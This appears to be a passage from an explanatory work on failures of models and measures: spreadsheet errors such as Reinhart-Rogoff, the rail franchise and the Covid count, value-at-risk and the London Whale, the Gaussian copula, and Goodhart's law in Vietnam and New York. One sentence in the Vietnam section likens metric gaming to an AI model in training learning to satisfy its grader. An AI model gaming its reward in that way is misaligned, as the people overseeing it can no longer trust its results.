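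Excluding some years and weighting countries equally distorted the result far more together than separately, mainly because of New Zealand. It had five high-debt years, with average growth of 2.6 percent, but the exclusions left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. Equal weighting then made that year count as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, when growth averaged 2.4 percent. The omitted rows lowered the result by only another 0.3 points, because Belgium was the only one of the five missing countries that still had any high-debt years.

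The Excel formula error accounts for about 0.3 points of the 2.3-point difference, so the popular story that it produced the result, which the World Economic Forum's guide repeats, is mostly wrong. The rest of the difference came mainly from choices about data and weighting, which no program for finding formula errors would have flagged.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error in April 2013 but denied leaving out data selectively. They said they had not yet checked the early New Zealand figures when they wrote the paper. They defended equal weighting as a way to stop a country with a long spell of high debt from dominating the average. They also pointed out that the original paper had reported median growth of 1.6 percent for the high-debt group, and that their later work found growth of 2.3 percent in high-debt periods against 3.5 percent otherwise. Equal weighting is reasonable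 in general, since a country's successive years aren't independent evidence, but it is hard to defend letting one bad year represent New Zealand.

The corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt, but no sudden fall at 90 percent of GDP. They also do not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt relative to GDP.

The paper's influence is harder to measure than the error. In the LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, Pollin calls it an intellectual bulwark of austerity and notes that the US congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn cited it. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had never regarded austerity as the only answer to debt. Politicians used the paper to argue for cuts, but they also faced large deficits and nervous lenders. The citations don't show that any government would have chosen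 a different budget without it.

Either author could have found the missing rows by counting the countries in the average. This was harder for outsiders, who did not have the spreadsheet. The paper had appeared in a journal's conference issue without the usual refereeing, and the politicians who quoted it had little reason to test a result that supported them. Three years passed before someone tried to reproduce the number, failed, and asked for the spreadsheet.

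### The West Coast rail franchise: a model built for something else

In January 2012 Britain's Department for Transport invited companies to bid to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. Companies set up to run a franchise have little money of their own, and the department has to deal with the consequences if one fails, so it planned to require risky bidders to get a promise of a loan from their parent company. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes how officials decided the size of those loans. Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid.

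Officials used a model containing 500 possible paths for the economy. They told bidders that they would keep increasing the loan until the risk of default was acceptable, and internally set the limit at 4.4 percent, or 22 of the 500 paths. But analysts had built the model to work out how the department and the train company should share the effects of economic swings on revenue. The project team knew early on that the model was not designed for setting the size of loans and that there was no time to build one that was.

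The model converted future amounts into 2010 prices, but officials read them as being in the prices of the years when the money would be needed. This mistake made the loan figures nearly 50 percent too low.

In a separate problem, the model used a value of 1.4 for how strongly revenue responds to GDP, while guidance to bidders gave 1.8 for a related calculation. With 1.8 in the model, some loans would have been two or three times as large as those the department requested. Ernst & Young, which tested the model for the inquiry, estimated that if the value were 1.8, the default rate with the loans actually set could be about 30 percent instead of 4.4 percent.

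A committee set the final loans by its own judgement, so these errors did not directly determine them. On 20 June officials told one bidder, Virgin, to expect a loan of about £72 million. After further adjustments to the bids, the department's calculations put Virgin's loan at zero. The committee met on 27 June and set the loans at £40 million for Virgin and an extra £140 million for its rival First. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the guidance that committed the department to following the model. Among other things, the committee discussed whether a larger loan might drive First out of the competition.

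Papers for senior officials and the minister nevertheless stated that the department had calculated the loans to keep the risk of default at 4.4 percent. The papers thus used the model to justify numbers it had not produced. The department announced First as the winner on 15 August, Virgin went to court, and the government cancelled the competition on 3 October. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that reimbursing the four bidders would cost an estimated £40 million.

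Laidlaw took no view on whether First would have won a properly run competition, so the model's share of the blame is uncertain. How far this was a spreadsheet failure is also debatable. Laidlaw's report calls the tool a model, while Thorne and Collins count it among spreadsheet failures because its logic and assumptions were faulty.

Several people could have caught the confusion over prices. The analysts who built the model apparently thought their job was to supply it, not to check whether its results made sense. The inquiry found no record of an independent audit of the model. The department had hired outside financial advisers for most earlier franchises, but this time, during spending cuts, it used them only for one narrow assignment. Internal auditors considered reviewing the competition, but officials objected about timing and resources, and the auditors agreed to study its lessons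 after it ended.

The bidders had the strongest motive to look for errors, but the department did not give them the model. Officials feared that the bidders would challenge a model built only for internal use. The department instead issued a simplified table with the same error about prices. The cancellation led the government to write guidance on checking its models.

### The Covid-19 cases that did not fit

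In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive Covid-19 test results to Public Health England (PHE), which compiled the national count. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's account of what went wrong. A laboratory sent its results as a plain text list, which can be any length. PHE loaded the list into Excel, which holds at most 1,048,576 rows, or 65,536 in older versions that PHE may still have been using. Excel cut off any rows beyond the limit.

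According to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*, Public Health England discovered the problem overnight on 2 October. The error had left 15,841 cases out of the daily figures since 25 September. The BBC calculated that adding the missing cases raised the North West's count for the week to 1 October by 92.6 percent, although some of the increase came from results that arrived late. Anyone using the original figures to judge how fast the virus was spreading there would have been badly misled.

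Computer Weekly's *Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported* (2020) reports PHE's assurance that people who tested positive still got their results "in the normal way". The harm came from health officials not learning of the cases in time.

Comparing the number of rows each laboratory sent with the number that reached the database would have revealed the problem. Proofreading the sheet would not have, because no formula was wrong and every number left in the file could be correct. Thorne and Collins include a count like this among the basic checks to make before relying on a spreadsheet. PHE was best placed to make the comparison, since it received the original files and ran the database. Probably nobody noticed sooner because a shortened list still looks complete and the daily totals remained believable.

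### Spreadsheets made with AI

People now ask AI systems to build spreadsheets, and researchers have begun testing the results. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) gave the wall problem to an Excel tool running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date. The tool got the right numbers but left out the formulas, so nobody could reuse the sheet with new inputs. When the researchers asked for a version with input fields, it produced one they considered nearly perfect. In another run with a slightly different request, the same follow-up produced a damaged file with some formulas right, some wrong and some missing.

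Newer systems do much better on harder work, but they still make mistakes. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 76.67 percent, on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well systems build financial models. The score isn't comparable with Panko's cell error rate of 3.9 percent, because a lost mark might reflect poor layout or a wrong total. *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models in Excel* (2026) found that an AI assistant could greatly shorten the work, but an experienced economist still had to review it in detail.

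AI may be just as useful for checking spreadsheets. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models* compared an AI agent's reviews of four industry models with independent human reviews, and the agent detected all of the major and moderate problems. The sample is small, and human inspectors missed about 40 percent of errors in Panko's experiments, so matching human reviewers' findings does not show that a spreadsheet is correct. A better test would be to plant known errors, as those experiments did, and count how many the agent finds.

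## Risk models in finance: value-at-risk and the Gaussian copula

The spreadsheet failures that Thorne and Collins collected include a division error at JPMorgan that made a group of traders' positions look safer than they were. The error was in a calculation of value-at-risk, a measure of how much the traders could lose in a day. Even when calculated correctly, value-at-risk leaves out the size of the worst losses. Several people at the bank also badly wanted the figure to be lower.

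### What value-at-risk measures

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year.

The simplest way to calculate VaR assumes that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a $100 million position has a daily volatility (standard deviation) of 1 percent, or $1 million, its one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million, because 1 percent of outcomes in a normal distribution fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. For a 95% VaR the multiplier is 1.65, which gives $1.65 million.

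Banks can also use past results directly. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports a regulator's description of JPMorgan's method, which averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, or one eighth of them. On a bell curve, the average of the worst eighth lies about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean. That is also the cutoff for the worst 5% of outcomes, which is why the bank could call the result a 95% VaR. The method assumes that the coming days will resemble the past year, so the same position gets a lower VaR after a calm year than after a turbulent one.

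VaR gives the threshold where the worst losses begin, but it does not measure how large those losses are. If the $100 million position really follows a bell curve, this hardly matters, because losses on the worst 1 percent of days average $2.67 million, only a little more than the VaR. But a trader might sell insurance against a rare event, collecting a small premium every day and paying out $50 million on one day in 200. The trader loses money on only 0.5 percent of days, so the 99% VaR shows no loss, and it would show none even if the payout were $5 billion. Credit derivatives, the contracts in JPMorgan's case, can behave much like this, since one side collects regular premiums and pays if a company defaults.

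VaR is useful because it lets a bank compare the risk of very different holdings, and because anyone can check it by counting the days when losses exceeded it, as regulators still do. According to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*, the bank's losses exceeded its regulatory VaR on two of the 65 trading days in the second quarter of 2025, by as much as 50 percent. That made six such days in nine months, when a 99% VaR should produce about two, and the bank's capital requirement went up. The count is a good test of whether the VaR threshold is set correctly, but it ignores the size of the losses beyond that threshold, so a loss of twice the VaR counts the same as a loss of fifty times the VaR.

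### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits the bank did not need for lending. A few of its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, and their trades grew so large that other traders called the person behind them the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The Senate subcommittee reconstructed what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded calls and messages.

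The investment office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the London trades pushed VaR over both limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days. On 23 January the risk staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected a new VaR model to bring the figure down by then. Dimon and Hogan both replied "I approve." Dimon later told the subcommittee that such decisions normally took "seconds".

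The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. For the same positions on that day, the investment office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

The case for a new model was respectable. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who built it, pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded the old VaR on any day in the previous year, when they should have exceeded a 95% VaR on about a dozen days. If the days were independent, the chance of this with a correct model would be about three in a million. So the old model very probably overstated the risk of an ordinary day in 2011. This was weak evidence about 2012, though, because the traders were about to triple the portfolio.

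The bank also wanted lower figures because senior managers had told the investment office to cut its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent a plan to cut these assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, noted in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a May 2013 letter to bank regulators, that the traders put the cost of selling positions at between $400 million and $516 million.

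Hagan had never designed a VaR model before and worked alongside the traders, whose supervisor pressed for quick results. The new model gave lower figures than the old one. Hagan had expected higher ones, and told the subcommittee that the reason was not entirely clear because Hagan had never fully understood the old model. When the limits were breached, Martin-Artajo wrote to Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the people who had to approve the work. They normally compared a new model with the old one for several months. This time they did little testing, found several problems, and approved the model on the promise of repairs that nobody completed.

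Someone recommended lowering the investment office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but the managers did not change it, so the limit that had been too tight in January was now generous. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained to the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once".

### The sum and the average

Hagan said the office never provided enough money to automate the model, so he entered data by hand into several spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours. People often make mistakes in spreadsheets, so errors were likely. The bank's reviewers had called the process "error prone" before approving it.

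The bank's task force, which published its findings in January 2013, found that one formula measured changes in rates wrongly. It was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by the average of the two, but it divided by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110:

- Dividing by the average gives 10 / 105, or 9.5 percent.
- Dividing by the sum gives 10 / 210, or 4.8 percent.

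The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change and any volatility calculated from those changes. The output would not have looked strange, because 4.8 percent is a believable movement. The task force concluded that the mistake had probably halved the volatility and lowered the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presents the error as a warning about Excel.

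The evidence does not establish that this formula error explains why the reported VaR fell by half. The error affected the rates that went into the model, but the model also used a different method from its predecessor, contained an untested component, and had errors in its correlation estimates. Correcting the formula would not have provided the missing tests or the lower limit.

### How much of the loss the model caused

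Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Bruno Iksil, the trader in charge, later wrote that he had wanted to take on more credit risk in January but couldn't because he had to keep VaR down. Under the old model, the office would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January. By 6 April its VaR would have been $192 million, compared with $68 million under the new model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the growth "would not have been possible" without the new model, and Dimon told Congress that the model had let the traders take more risk and contributed to what happened.

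The subcommittee's conclusion is probably too strong. Dimon and Hogan had raised the bank's limit on the day they were asked, and they could have raised it again. Managers also tolerated repeated breaches of other limits, including those on the portfolio's sensitivity to credit prices. Because of the new model, they did not have to decide in February and March whether to enforce a VaR limit, but their record in January suggests they might not have enforced it.

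They also rejected a much stronger warning from another model. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress, with 99 percent confidence. The bank's central research team put the potential loss at just under $2 billion on 4 January and $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. In early March the team reported $6.3 billion, based on the positions held on 22 February. Peter Weiland, the investment office's head of market risk, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers "look like garbage". The head of the research team attributed the latest increase to $33 billion of new positions, but the traders disputed this and made some of their largest trades later that month.

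Levin's letter treats the warning as proof that a risk model can predict losses accurately, because the eventual loss of $6.2 billion was so close to the model's figure. The warning deserved attention, but the match was partly luck, since the traders kept changing the portfolio after the calculation. The credit markets of 2012 were also fairly calm, while a 99 percent stress figure is a loss that should occur in only about one year in 100. Losing that much in a calm year may mean that the estimate was too low.

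Even the old VaR model missed much of the risk. An internal email listed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record put the bank's holding in one credit index at $82.2 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of trading by the entire market. VaR estimated losses over one day in an ordinary market, but the bank could not sell a holding that large in a day, and trying to would drive down the price. According to Levin's letter, the portfolio's single-day losses reached $415 million and $570 million, two to three times the old model's April figure.

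Those daily losses are not entirely reliable, because the traders had been valuing their positions too favourably, which no risk formula made them do. The bank later added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses to correct the valuations. It also reported its first-quarter results in April without revealing that it had changed the VaR model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* compares the $67 million VaR in that report with the $129 million that the bank published after the loss became known.

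JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) calls the investment office's judgment, execution and reporting of problems to superiors "poor". The task force's final report extended the criticism to Dimon, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told" (quoted in the magazine CFO). Dividing responsibility this way seems fair, because the traders took the risk and hid part of the loss, and their managers failed to stop them. The model removed a constraint that those managers had already shown they would relax on request.

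### Defaults that come together

VaR describes how a portfolio's value moves from day to day. Investors in a pool of loans also need to know how many borrowers will default at the same time. Before the 2008 crisis, banks and rating agencies usually estimated this with the Gaussian copula.

In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The mezzanine tranche above it loses money only after the lowest is wiped out, and the senior tranche loses money last. The senior tranche's safety depends less on the average number of defaults than on whether borrowers all default in the same year.

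The usual one-factor version gives each borrower *i* a score made of two parts:

*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*ᵢ

- *M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone.
- *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck.
- *ρ* is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores, from 0 to 1.

*M* and every *Z*ᵢ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the overall chance of default is *p*. For *p* = 5 percent, the threshold is −1.645.

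In a large pool individual luck averages out, so the share of borrowers who default depends only on *M*:

share defaulting = *N*( (*N*⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* × *M*) / √(1 − *ρ*) )

Here *N* turns a score into the probability of falling below it, and *N*⁻¹ does the reverse. In a one-in-100 bad year, *M* is −2.326. With *p* = 5 percent and *ρ* = 0.1, the expression in brackets is (−1.645 + 0.316 × 2.326) / 0.949 = −0.96, and 17 percent of the borrowers default. With *ρ* = 0.3, the expression is −0.44, and 33 percent default.

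| Correlation | Defaults in a middling year | In a one-in-10 bad year | In a one-in-100 bad year | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 10% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 13% | 33% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 15% | 60% | 7.5% |

The average default rate is 5 percent in every row. A higher correlation makes most years better and the worst years much worse, so an investor would see a run of good years before finding out that the correlation was high.

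Now suppose that a senior tranche loses money only after the pool has lost 20 percent of its value, and that lenders recover nothing from a borrower who defaults. At a correlation of 0.1, the tranche loses nothing in the one-in-100 year. At 0.3, the pool loses 33 percent in such a year and the tranche absorbs 13 points of that, or about 16 percent of the tranche's value. The tranche is also more than ten times as likely to lose money as it is at 0.1. Inspecting individual loans would not reveal the difference, because each loan still has a 5 percent chance of default.

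### Where the formula came from

In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace this model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked out the large-pool formula between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together and chose the bell curve because it was the standard assumption. JPMorgan used the same kind of correlation in CreditMetrics, a system it released in 1997. Both models covered a single period, so they predicted whether a company would default within it, but not when.

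David Li, who had trained in actuarial science and statistics, removed that restriction in papers from 1999 and 2000. Actuaries had been studying annuities that pay until both members of a couple have died. They usually treated the two deaths as independent, although people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. Frees, Carriere and Valdez allowed for this with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution, and found that doing so reduced the value of such annuities by about 5 percent. Li treated a company's default like a death. In the formula above, this means replacing *p* with the chance that a company defaults by a given date, so that one model covers every date.

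Copulas can have many shapes, and the Gaussian copula is derived from the bell curve. It is convenient because a single number, *ρ*, can describe how all the borrowers depend on each other. But it tends to underestimate how often extreme events occur in real markets, as even a young modeller who liked it admitted to MacKenzie and Spears.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

The largest losses came from CDOs whose pools contained tranches of other mortgage securities. These were typically mezzanine tranches backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. The tranches had ratings such as BBB, well below the top rating of AAA, but most of the new CDO could still receive an AAA rating if the tranches in its pool seemed unlikely to fail together.

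In *A device for being able to book P&L*, the companion to their history of the Gaussian copula, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) explain how the rating agencies assessed CDOs made up of mortgage securities. One group of analysts rated the securities, and a separate group then rated the CDO using methods originally made for pools of company debt. Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator, introduced in November 2001, assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The analysts had little data on this correlation and relied largely on judgement.

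The formula shows why 0.3 was a poor choice. Individual luck averages out within a large pool of mortgages, so the pool's losses depend mostly on the shared factor, the housing market. In an example with 100 large pools that depend on the same *M*, and a correlation between borrowers of only 0.1, a CDO buys the tranche of each pool that absorbs losses between 10 and 20 percent. In the one-in-100 year, 17 percent of borrowers default in every pool, so each tranche loses about 70 percent of its value. The CDO's own senior tranche loses more than half its value, even if it is protected against the first 30 percent of the CDO's losses. Buying from 100 pools instead of one has given no protection. Real pools differed by region and lender, so their losses would not have been perfectly correlated, but they would have been far more correlated than those of the borrowers inside them.

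The estimates of *p* were also based on limited data. Subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, and since then house prices had risen almost constantly and there had been only one mild recession. The ratings had therefore not been tested against a national fall in house prices, just as Crater had not been tested on foam like the piece that hit Columbia. An error in *p* matters nearly as much as an error in correlation. If the true chance of default is 10 percent instead of 5, then 28 percent of borrowers default in the one-in-100 year even when the correlation is 0.1.

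The ratings failed, and MacKenzie and Spears report that CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities lost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Losses of that size could bring down a global institution. The banks' derivatives departments, which used more sophisticated versions of the copula for company debt, lost closer to $1 billion.

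### Did the formula fool Wall Street?

The best-known account of the copula's role is Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), published in Wired with the line "The Formula that Killed Wall Street". Salmon wrote that Li's formula would be remembered as instrumental in causing the losses, and that people ignored warnings about its limits because the formula was making them so much money. Some of those warnings were public. The Rumpus' *Copula Mori* (2009) mentions a 2005 Wall Street Journal story about a formula that had "Burned Some Big Investors".

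MacKenzie and Spears think Salmon was wrong to concentrate on Li. The rating agencies mostly used single-period models like those that predated Li's work. Standard & Poor's adopted Li's approach only in December 2005, and Fitch kept its older method. MacKenzie and Spears give more weight to the division between the two groups of analysts, the default estimates based on good years, and the decision to treat mortgage securities like company debt.

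They also dispute that the formula's users believed in it. They conducted 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the mathematicians who build models for banks and funds. Eight of the interviews with quants took place before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Of the five quants in this group who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, four were critical, including people who had helped develop it, and one called it "fundamentally flawed".

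Critics' main complaint about the Gaussian copula, which was easy to verify, was that quants had to use different correlations to reproduce the market prices of different tranches in the same pool of loans, with a higher one for the senior tranche than for the mezzanine. A pool should have one correlation, whichever tranche an investor buys, so quants were adjusting the model to match prices that it was supposed to explain.

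Banks kept using the Gaussian copula because other practices depended on it, including how they paid traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 when the bank's model values it at 95. The profit of 5 counts towards this year's bonus if the bank recognises it at once, but only 0.5 counts if the bank spreads it over ten years, and the trader will probably have left before the rest is recognised. Accountants allowed immediate recognition only when they trusted the valuation and believed that the trader had offset the risks, and they judged both by the model that everyone else used. One quant described the model's most important role as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

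Pricing also kept banks using the copula. A quant asked MacKenzie and Spears to imagine inventing a much better model. As long as other banks set prices with the copula, trades based on the better model would appear to lose money, perhaps for years, and the bank's risk controllers would object to them. Every month a service called Totem asked banks to price the same imaginary CDOs and showed them how close their prices were to the average. The easiest way to stay close was to use the standard model. JPMorgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

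The copula also gave traders a common way to negotiate prices. Two traders could agree on a correlation of 12 percent in the evening and work out the price the next morning, after the market had moved. This required both sides to have similar models, though two banks' programs could still turn the same correlation into slightly different prices. By the later 2000s quants had published alternatives they liked better, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank using one, and it was a fairly small participant in the market. After the copula failed to reproduce market prices at all on many days of the crisis, the banks modified it and kept using it.

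O'Neil (2012), in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, welcomed this research for drawing attention to the pressures on quants inside banks. As a remedy, explaining the formula's flaws to these quants would have achieved little, because they could already list them.

Still, five opinions from before the crisis are a small sample, and they came from specialists in company debt, who were not responsible for the biggest losses. Others may well have been fooled by the models. After a sudden market upset in May 2005, a banker told the Financial Times that people had thought the models "almost infallible", though one quant insisted to MacKenzie and Spears that "no-one is that stupid". Many investors in mortgage CDOs relied on the rating and did little analysis of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank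 stare because the firm had none.

The people who assembled the CDOs understood the ratings well enough to exploit them. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its CDO Evaluator, so a bank could test a pool before submitting it. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. Because a high yield usually means that investors consider a security risky, the programs were selecting securities that investors considered riskier than the agencies' models indicated. Each pool built this way made the AAA rating a worse guide to safety.

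## Measures that replaced the goal: Vietnam and New York's fire stations

Bankers deliberately exploited a measure when they searched for the highest-yielding securities that would still earn an AAA rating, but a measure can also displace its goal without anyone intending it. Organisations cannot easily observe progress in a war or safety from fire, so they report a proxy, such as the number of enemy dead or the time a fire engine takes to arrive. Senior people use these numbers to hand out money and promotions, so the people below them start trying to improve the numbers, much as an AI model in training may learn to produce whatever its grader rewards.

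The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's version is more worrying because he predicted damage to the work itself as well as to the statistics.

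### Counting the dead

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for numbers. After a fight, units reported how many enemy bodies they had counted, and the total became a standard measure of success.

Even an accurate total would not have shown how many recruits the enemy could find or how long they would keep fighting. Commanders still had reason to care about it. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation that Kinnard overheard in Vietnam. A colonel commanding a brigade told a general that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that the colonel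 could be replaced.

A colonel who wanted a higher body count could search harder for the enemy. But he could raise the total just as well by guessing, counting bodies twice or counting dead civilians as guerrillas, and a distant headquarters could not easily check. The encyclopedia article *Vietnam War body count controversy* quotes a 1970 Army study in which junior officers said superiors gave them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough.

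Kinnard later became a political scientist, and in 1974 he sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64 percent, or about 111, completed it. Of these, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated", and one called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Fifty-five percent considered the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with American ones, misleading.

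The survey collected opinions two to nine years after the events, so it can't show how inaccurate the counts were. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the answer they chose. Still, these generals had little to gain from admitting that reports from their own commands were false.

### Grading the hamlets

Body counts also did not show who controlled the countryside, which the Americans were trying to secure and win over through a programme called pacification. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the US mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, the American adviser in each district filled in a form about every hamlet in it. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how the system worked and how far other observers agreed with its results.

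The form covered 35 topics. Advisers graded the hamlet from A to E on indicators such as Viet Cong attacks, defences, the conduct of local government, medical care, schools and public works. They also noted problems such as refugees, Viet Cong taxation and misconduct by friendly troops. Staff in the province reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them for the whole country.

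Pool and colleagues gave each hamlet a single score by counting an A as 5, a B as 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, then taking the average. If one hamlet got a B on every security indicator and a D on every development indicator, and another got the reverse, both would average 3, a C, provided there were equal numbers of each kind of indicator. Yet only the first hamlet would be safe. *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)*, a statistical study by the research organisation RAND, found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the items had in common. Reporting a separate grade for each factor would therefore have kept most of the information that a single average mixed together.

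The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to test the system, and its researchers began fieldwork in August 1967. They questioned advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, separate teams of Saigon University students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into grades, and the figures below are the correlations between those grades and the advisers' grades.

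| Whose view the advisers' grades were compared with | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Researchers, judging from the interviews | .23 | .53 | .14 |
| Villagers | .07 | not calculated | not calculated |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" and reasonably reliable for security trends. The security figures support this fairly well, especially since errors in the interviews would lower the correlations even if the advisers were right. The case for the overall grade is much weaker. It rests partly on how often two grades fell within one letter of each other. Advisers' and villagers' grades were that close in 69 percent of hamlets, but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 67 percent.

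Some of the disagreement may have come from the villagers, who had reasons to be careful with strangers and knew about only some of the topics. But many advisers were also poorly placed to judge. Of the 40 advisers, 22 could not speak Vietnamese, and 30 named the South Vietnamese district chief as a source, even though the form graded the local government's performance. Advisers also travelled less where they thought security was low. Of the 11 in such districts, 7 visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, compared with 3 of the 14 who thought security was high. Security also limited the interviewers, who could not enter any hamlet graded E or under Viet Cong control.

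The advisers' grades also tended to be optimistic. Their average was more than a full letter above the researchers' own in 7 of the 28 districts, and that far below in only one. Pool and colleagues replied that a steady bias does not affect the trend, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high still shows a day getting warmer. This is a good defence as long as the bias stays the same, but growing pressure for good news would produce a rising trend by itself. The researchers looked for advisers raising their grades over the course of a tour and found no sign of it, but the system was only seven months old when they started.

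They said they had tested only whether observers agreed, and could not test whether the grades were true because nobody had an independent measure of pacification. They also saw that the grades could be used to judge the advisers, so they urged the Army to evaluate advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and to let advisers change a grade without justifying it. An adviser who changed a grade only because of a better understanding of the hamlet would mark the new grade with an asterisk, so that nobody in Saigon would think the hamlet itself had changed.

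After a revision in 1970, a computer worked out the grade instead of the adviser. Advisers answered more specific questions, such as whether local forces had met the enemy once that month, more than once or not at all. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a guide to the software, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible grade and adjusts it after each answer. Suppose a hamlet is equally likely to be a B or a D, and that repeated contact with the enemy occurs in 10 percent of B hamlets and 40 percent of D hamlets. If the adviser reports repeated contact, the chance of a D rises from 50 percent to 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 80 percent.

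This made it harder to award a B just because a superior wanted one. It also moved much of the judgement into the assumed percentages, which somebody still had to estimate, and the same advisers still supplied the answers.

### The square-root law

New York City's fire alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters barely changed. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, went out more than 8,000 times a year. In 1968 the city brought in RAND, which until then had worked mostly for the military. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives a first-hand account of the work, as Peter Kolesar was one of the researchers.

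Surrounded by maps of fires and fire stations, Kolesar wondered aloud why there was no general law for how many companies a district needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that the distance an engine travels falls with the square root of the number of companies. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives the formula:

*D* = *c* × √(*A*/*N*)

- *D* is the average distance from a fire to the closest available company, in miles.
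- *A* is the area of the district in square miles.
- *N* is the number of companies available when the alarm comes in.
- *c* is a constant that depends on the street layout and how the companies are spread out.

If *N* companies divide a district equally, each covers an area of *A*/*N*. If that area is a square, its sides are √(*A*/*N*) long, and distances inside it are proportional to that length. For a station in the middle of a square with a grid of streets, the average trip is half the length of a side, so *c* is 0.5.

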